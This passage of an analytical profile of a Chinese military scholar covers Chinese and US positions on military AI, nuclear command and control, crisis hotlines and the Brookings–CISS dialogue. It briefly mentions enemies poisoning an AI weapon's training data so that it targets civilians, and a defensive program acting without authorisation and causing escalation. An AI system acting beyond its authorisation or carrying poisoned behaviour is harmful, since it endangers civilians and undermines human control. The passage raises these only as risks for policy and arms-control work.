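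One strength of the Chinese position is that a ban on the worst weapons could be a first step, with rules for the others to follow. According to Saalman's 2026 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, China argued in 2024 that sorting acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones requires a legal instrument. Such an instrument would bind governments more firmly than voluntary principles. But China has stayed out of the voluntary declarations from the 2023 and 2024 international summits on responsible military AI, and a treaty is not close. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in a lecture at Tsinghua that a global convention on military AI was unlikely in the short term, Carol Yang reported.

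In March 2026 the Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that humans must keep control of "all relevant weapon systems", according to China Daily (2026). Jiang was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI and had used AI tools extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The word "relevant" lets Beijing decide which weapons the principle covers.

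These are the government's positions, and Yao has not endorsed or criticised them in any public statement found. Her 2019 remark fits them rather badly, because she was worried that machines that replace soldiers make war easier. A perfectly controllable machine can do that, and the Chinese definition would leave such a machine legal.

### From early warning to launch

*Nuclear command and control* consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. AI could be used at several points in this system, with different dangers at each.

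Early-warning systems use radars and satellites to look for missile launches, and their software has to separate a real launch from a fire, a test or a sensor fault. AI can combine more data more quickly than human analysts can. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers must train and test the AI on simulations and peacetime records. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles after its satellites misread sunlight on clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

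Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even an accurate warning system can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. Over a million days, it would give about 1,000 false alarms for one real one. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would still be about 100 for every real attack. That improvement would be valuable, but it would not justify launching on the basis of an alarm alone. It might also be dangerous if officers came to trust the system more than those odds justify. In a crisis, an attack is more likely and an alarm deserves more weight, but a mistake would also do the most damage.

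Yao described China as a country that waits until it has been hit before retaliating. Such a country can survive a false alarm by doing nothing, but one that launches on warning cannot. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward*, Beijing has more reason to use AI to process early-warning data as it moves towards a launch-on-warning posture. Chinese experts disagree about how vulnerable using AI would make the system.

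Decision support follows warning. Software estimates what the enemy is doing, predicts how many missiles will survive and ranks the possible responses. A leader still chooses, but from the software's list and with perhaps ten minutes to question it. Speaking about military AI in general at the 2025 panel, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, warned that it shortens the time people have to react and so raises the risk of misjudgement and unintended escalation.

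Communications systems carry orders to launch or hold fire to the nuclear forces. AI could route messages around damaged links and detect intruders in the network, but it can also help the intruders. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese experts expect that AI-assisted cyberattacks could disrupt nuclear infrastructure and increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Leaders who fear losing contact with their missiles have a reason to order a launch early.

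The last step is launch authority, which in China rests with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body. In a nuclear war, the commission's orders would probably go straight to the launch units, according to a 2024 American study that Saalman cites. Handing this authority to a machine is obviously dangerous, but it has some logic for a country that expects to be struck first, because a machine could retaliate even if the attack killed every leader. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose, although officers in a bunker reportedly had to act before any missiles were launched.

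Some Chinese experts see benefits in AI here. In a 2018 report for CISS, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear powers distrust each other. They also thought AI could help inspectors verify disarmament. Their argument about reconnaissance is sound when the information is reassuring, but the same reconnaissance can help an attacker find the other side's missiles.

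### What Biden and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The first sentence applies to launch authority. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, points out that the sentence does not cover other uses of AI in nuclear command. A president would still comply with it by personally ordering a launch on the advice of a program that had misread radar data. Saltini and Pan (2024) similarly argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that keeping a person in the decision does not address all the risks. The statement also does not define human control, provides no way to check compliance and has no legal force.

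Biden and Xi's statement mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but readers sometimes find more in it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, took it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). He may be right about the consensus, but the statement did not go that far. The American government made a wider commitment in 2022, when it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" arguably includes early warning and decision support, but the two governments did not adopt that wording together.

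China's language has since become vaguer. Saalman notes that the arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to an earlier formula, human control over "relevant weapon systems", without explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. This makes the 2024 statement harder to build on, though Beijing has not necessarily abandoned it, since a general principle can include nuclear weapons. The Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025 that might have confirmed or dropped the 2022 US commitment.

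Even so, a narrow promise has some value. Both governments gave up little to make it, and neither had to reveal anything about its forces. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), which introduces a University of Pennsylvania research project on the subject, suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than other nuclear agreements.

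Yao has made no known public comment on the 2024 statement or on AI in nuclear command. A promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions would fit her account of China as retaliating only after an attack, but this is an inference from her older papers.

### Finding the missiles

The two uses of AI that most threaten a small nuclear arsenal are locating mobile missiles on land and submarines at sea. An attacker could use AI in these ways to weaken China's second-strike capability without interfering with its command system, before anyone in Beijing had to make a decision.

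A mobile launcher survives because the enemy's information about it goes out of date. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need an hour to spot it in a satellite image, and a missile then needs 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres of where it was photographed, a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to three minutes, the distance falls to 22 kilometres and the circle to about 1,500 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search further.

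That is a large gain for the attacker, but the circle is still too big for one warhead, and the missile's flight now accounts for 30 of the 33 minutes. Faster analysis becomes much more dangerous when sensors can follow the launcher continuously and send corrections to a weapon in flight, or when the weapon is launched from nearby. For submarines, AI can pick faint patterns out of ocean noise, but only if a sensor is near enough to record them. Chinese experts still disagree about how well remote sensing works under water, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

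Chinese military researchers have warned that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, according to a New York Times article of 23 November 2026 by Chris Buckley, who reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Stanciuc (2026) summarised the article in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. Two of the researchers, from AMS, wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Sun Chenghao of CISS told the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing.

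The 90-second figure is two Chinese researchers' estimate of what the United States could achieve, and the United States has announced no such procedure. Military researchers also have a professional interest in describing threats, and their papers do not prove what China's leaders believe. But the leadership's behaviour is consistent with the same fear. China now has about 320 of its desert silos, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. It is also testing AI to help its own missiles evade defences, so it does not see the technology only as an American threat.

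Jia and Wang, who expected AI to support the balance between great powers, concluded in 2020 that it would not affect strategic stability based on nuclear deterrence. A simple calculation partly supports this conclusion. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances are independent, five launchers survive on average and the chance that none survives is only about 0.5%. The country hiding the launchers can also use AI to plan their movements and design decoys. Chen and Zhu wrote in 2018 that a country could respond to AI-induced instability by strengthening its silos and preserving its ability to strike back.

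These reassurances have limits. The chances may not be independent, since a method that finds one launcher may find others of the same type. Five survivors are also few enough for missile defences to matter, as in the earlier example of interceptors facing a weakened force. Jia and Wang based their judgement on the AI of 2020, which they described as a tool for processing data by explicit rules. The United States probably could not be confident of destroying every Chinese missile today, but Chinese planners have to choose forces that will last for decades, and they cannot assume this will stay true.

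AI is a particular threat to the secrecy that Yao defended in Omaha. If AI gives an opponent a clearer idea of its likely losses, China can respond by hiding its forces better, building more of them or preparing to fire sooner. Building more would be hard to reconcile with her idea of a minimum force, and preparing to fire sooner would make China more dependent on warning systems, where an AI error could be fatal. She has not said publicly which she would choose.

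## Exchanges with US officials, crisis communication and unofficial AI talks

Yao's best-known exchanges with an American official took place at the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, where she questioned the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, in 2013 and 2014. The format let her put Chinese complaints to him directly but gave her no chance to follow up. In 2013 Hagel took six questions together and answered hers last.

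### Two rounds with Chuck Hagel

The Obama administration was then shifting forces to Asia under a policy it called the rebalance. In *Remarks by Secretary Hagel at the IISS Asia Security Summit*, Hagel (2013) said the navy would base 60% of its assets in the Pacific by 2020, and that the air force had assigned the region 60% of its overseas-based forces. Yao told him that experts inside and outside China saw the rebalance as an attempt to contain China's influence and offset the PLA's growing strength. American officials had denied this several times, she said, but "China is not convinced." She asked how he could assure China that these deployments were part of building a better relationship, and how he would choose between reassuring allies and engaging China when the two conflicted.

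Hagel replied that the United States welcomed a "strong and emerging and responsible China" and had been a Pacific power for 200 years. He said closer contact between the two militaries was the way to show China what America intended, because "you talk to each other". He did not answer her second question, which was harder. An American missile-defence ship sent to Japan reassures Tokyo and worries Beijing for the same reason, and talking does not change what the ship can do. Yao did not say what would convince China.

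*Hagel Addresses Chinese Concerns During Shangri-La Dialogue* (Parrish, 2013) reports that a senior American defence official later told reporters China was "the only country that is even questioning" whether Washington had a containment strategy. This was an exaggeration, since a Russian delegate, Igor Yurgens, had told Hagel in the same session that Russian and American experts used the term "dual containment" for American policy towards Russia and China.

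Hagel was blunter in 2014. He accused China of "destabilizing, unilateral actions" in the South China Sea and repeated that American forces would not abide by the *air defence identification zone* that China had declared over the East China Sea the previous November. In such a zone, which usually extends well beyond a country's airspace, the country asks aircraft to identify themselves. Erickson (2014), in *Shangri-La Dialogue 2014*, reproduces Yao's reply. She asked whether Japan had upset the status quo by nationalising some of the disputed Diaoyu Islands, which Japan calls the Senkakus, and how Washington could take no position on who owned the islands but still cover them with its defence treaty. She also asked whether repeating that commitment was itself "a sort of threat of force, coercion or intimidation", and which law China had broken, when some 20 countries had similar zones.

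Hagel said the difference was that other countries consulted their neighbours before announcing a zone. He added that Japan administered the islands, that the United States honoured its treaties, and that any change should come through international law. He named no law that China had violated, and he did not say whether Japan's nationalisation had changed the status quo. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought Hagel had handled Yao "with ease" (*Hagel at Shangri-La*). Yao told China Daily that she had not received direct answers or a chance to challenge the "wrong answers" (Zhao 2014, *Rapid-fire questions turn up heat on Hagel*).

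Yao had the stronger legal argument, since no treaty forbids these zones or requires a country to consult its neighbours about them. But she did not mention that, in practice, China demanded identification even from aircraft that were only crossing its zone, while the United States applies its rules to foreign aircraft heading for American airspace. Her question about coercion is also awkward for a scholar of deterrence, because a promise to defend an ally is a threat that takes effect only if the other side attacks first, and so is China's promise to retaliate for a nuclear attack.

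Zhao also reported that Yao had planned to ask about cooperation between the two militaries but dropped the question after hearing Hagel's remarks about China.

In 2016 she was a speaker herself and took more than a dozen questions on the South China Sea. Zhang (2016) reported in *Military scholar* that she advised governments to "downplay its importance" and complained that vague words such as "rules" and "norms" hid the actual disputes. By June 2017 the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2017) was calling her the former director of her AMS centre. She spoke that year about North Korea's nuclear weapons, describing Washington and Pyongyang as the main parties to the dispute and China as more than a bystander. *Reassured or Disappointed?* (Yao, 2017) mentions a PLA officer who challenged the new defence secretary, James Mattis, over Taiwan, but does not name the officer. She concluded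 that Mattis had largely kept Obama's policy but dropped its name. There is no known exchange between her and a defence secretary after 2014, though she may have asked questions that no newspaper reported.

### Hotlines, notifications and rules for encounters

Seven years after dropping her question on military cooperation, Yao wrote about the subject in *A China-US Cooperation Checklist* (2021), an article for the website China-US Focus. She put preventing a conflict that starts with a misjudgement or an accident and escalates at the top of her list. She argued that the two countries could no longer count on trust to keep them out of a crisis, so they had to improve their existing arrangements for managing one. She wanted them to update the code of behaviour for close encounters at sea and in the air, and to regulate how they used their communication channels. Her view of advance notice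 for exercises is less clear.

Yao saw bad relations as a reason to improve crisis communication, but China's defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, took them that year as a reason to doubt that Washington meant what it said. He said Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it "keeps boosting its military presence" in the region, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

The two governments have several tools for crisis communication, each suited to a different moment, and hotlines are for use once something has gone wrong. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence website, the presidents got a secure line in 1998 and the defence ministries got one in 2008, with video added in 2015. A hotline is useful only if someone answers and is authorised to speak.

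The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification* (2014) set up a way for the US and Chinese militaries to tell each other about major activities. It covers new policies and strategies as well as the observation of exercises, according to a news report republished by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. If Beijing already knows that an exercise is due, a fleet leaving port looks less like the start of an attack. A further arrangement lets either side notify the other of a crisis through the 2008 telephone link, but it is voluntary, according to the text published by the USC US-China Institute.

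Captains and pilots can apply rules for encounters on the spot, without a telephone call. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) covers encounters between naval vessels and between military aircraft. It at first had detailed rules only for ships, and those for aircraft were added in September 2015. Crews are supposed to keep a safe distance, talk by radio and avoid provocations such as mock attacks. Officers from both sides review encounters at meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998. Those meetings did not prevent the worst such accident, in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan and the Chinese pilot died.

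The usual American complaint is that China does not answer calls during crises. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Baptista and Chen's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Better communications equipment would not solve that problem. In 2024 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said he had told his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, that he would answer if Dong called, and hoped Dong would do the same, according to the Taipei Times' *US defense chief hails new era of security in Asia* (2024).

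Some Chinese defence scholars fear that an adversary who can rely on a hotline to calm a crisis will take more risks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. American ships and aircraft watch China from just outside its territorial limits, and a related worry is that rules making these encounters safer may also make the surveillance seem normal. At the 2017 conference in Singapore, Zhou Bo of China's defence ministry argued that the most direct way to avoid clashes at sea was to reduce close-range military activity that the other side considers unfriendly. Yao had complained in 2014 that whenever China opposed American surveillance, Washington accused it of endangering freedom of navigation.

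This argument has some merit, since danger does discourage some flights. But the United States flew such missions for decades without detailed rules, and the 2001 collision did not end them. Refusing to agree on safety would mostly have left the crews in more danger. China accepted the rules for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015. Yao called for an update in 2021, treating the rules as worth keeping, whatever she thought of the surveillance.

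The routine channel still worked in 2026. The two militaries reviewed typical encounters at MMCA talks in Hawaii in November 2025, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). They met there again on 28 and 29 May 2026 and assessed how well each side was following the rules, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*. It is much less certain that either side would answer the phone in a crisis. Hegseth announced new military channels after meeting Dong in November 2025, but RealClearWorld's *Why Beijing Ignores Washington's Red Phone* (2026) called such announcements a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect.

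### The Brookings–CISS dialogue on AI

While official contacts were intermittent, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, kept up a Track II dialogue on AI and security. It first met in Beijing on 23 October 2019, met again in Munich the following February, and then moved online because of the pandemic. Its leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. The participants kept their findings confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen published *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*.

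In the early rounds, the two teams discussed whether AI weapons should have forbidden targets, how much human oversight they needed, and whether some data should be off limits for training them. One worry was that an enemy might corrupt the training data so that a weapon mistook civilians for soldiers. Both teams agreed that AI weapons must comply with the laws of war and remain under appropriate human oversight or control. Fu thought a complete ban was unachievable, and the Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated. Allen noted that the agreements reflected the experts' views, not necessarily those of their governments.

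In October 2021, the fifth round worked through five hypothetical scenarios in which autonomous systems or AI caused a conflict to escalate. CISS (2021) does not describe the scenarios. The participants concluded that AI weapons need safeguards at every stage, from development to use, and particular restraint in high-risk areas. These conclusions are sensible but very general. Such an exercise is useful mainly for finding out which actions by a machine the other side would assume a government had ordered, and the published account does not cover this.

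The glossary is more concrete. According to CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024), by February 2023 the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two had reached a joint interpretation of 25. That is about a quarter of all the terms if the lists did not overlap, and about two fifths if every American term was also on the Chinese list. A year later, in Munich, the experts discussed the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality".

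This work is slow, but an agreement depends on it. China's official definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is so narrow that the two governments could sign the same ban and still disagree about nearly every weapon it covered.

By June 2026 the dialogue had run for 14 rounds and each side had published three reports on terminology, according to the Chinese edition of CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

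No available document shows that Yao took part in the dialogue. The interim report lists 17 members of the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels from the National Defense University, and she is not among them. It adds that a few important members "prefer not to be identified", but this doesn't indicate whether she was one of them. Fu and Allen's account of the first three rounds does not mention her. Nor does CISS (2020), which names several Chinese members in its report on a public session that December. She wrote none of the five Chinese essays in the 2026 report. Her only publicly documented connection to the dialogue is her post on the academic committee of CISS, the institution that runs it.

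### Official talks and the proposals of September 2026

Governments have found it harder than scholars to keep talking about AI. Biden and Xi agreed on official talks in November 2023, and the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024. They then held no formal dialogue on AI for two years. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume talks, as aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue*. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended limiting the talks to exchanges of technical practice on matters such as cyber threats and unreliable systems, and excluding export controls. It also recommended that technical experts join senior officials in the talks, because the Geneva meeting had stalled. At the start of September, Xiao Qian of CISS was still describing the new talks as upcoming.

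Two members of the Brookings–CISS dialogue published proposals that month in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only a human should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed explicit red lines to stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command on its own. He also proposed protecting energy, finance and healthcare systems and agreeing on a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without a shared definition, both countries could use the same words to justify quite different degrees of machine autonomy.

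These red lines are narrower than they sound because a person could still order a cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command without crossing them, and that may be the greater danger. Compliance would also be hard to check, since the victim of a cyberattack can rarely tell whether a person or a program started it.

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He described a scenario in which a defensive program responds automatically to suspicious network activity, and another country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. The first country could use the hotline to explain that its program had acted without authorisation. But a government that had ordered the attack could say the same, so the explanation would be persuasive only if the caller also helped to stop the program, for example by shutting it down or telling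 the victim how to block it. Automated systems may also leave only minutes for a decision, while the Chinese leadership can take days, according to Freeman. An AI hotline would therefore need officers who were authorised in advance to reply in a crisis, which is close to what Yao meant in 2021 by clearer protocols. She has made no known comment on the AI proposals.

Neither government publicly endorsed the two experts' proposals, but both soon took up something similar to the hotline. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials there proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. After the summit the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and "a bilateral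 communication channel for SI incidents". In its more reserved summary, China said that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must remain under human control.

Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI development. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals' actions easier to interpret without limiting their weapons. The MMCA talks are also confidence-building measures, and their record suggests that the two countries can sustain regular meetings more easily than they can talk in an emergency. The White House said the next exchange on AI would take place by November, but it had not happened when Lonergan wrote on 6 November.
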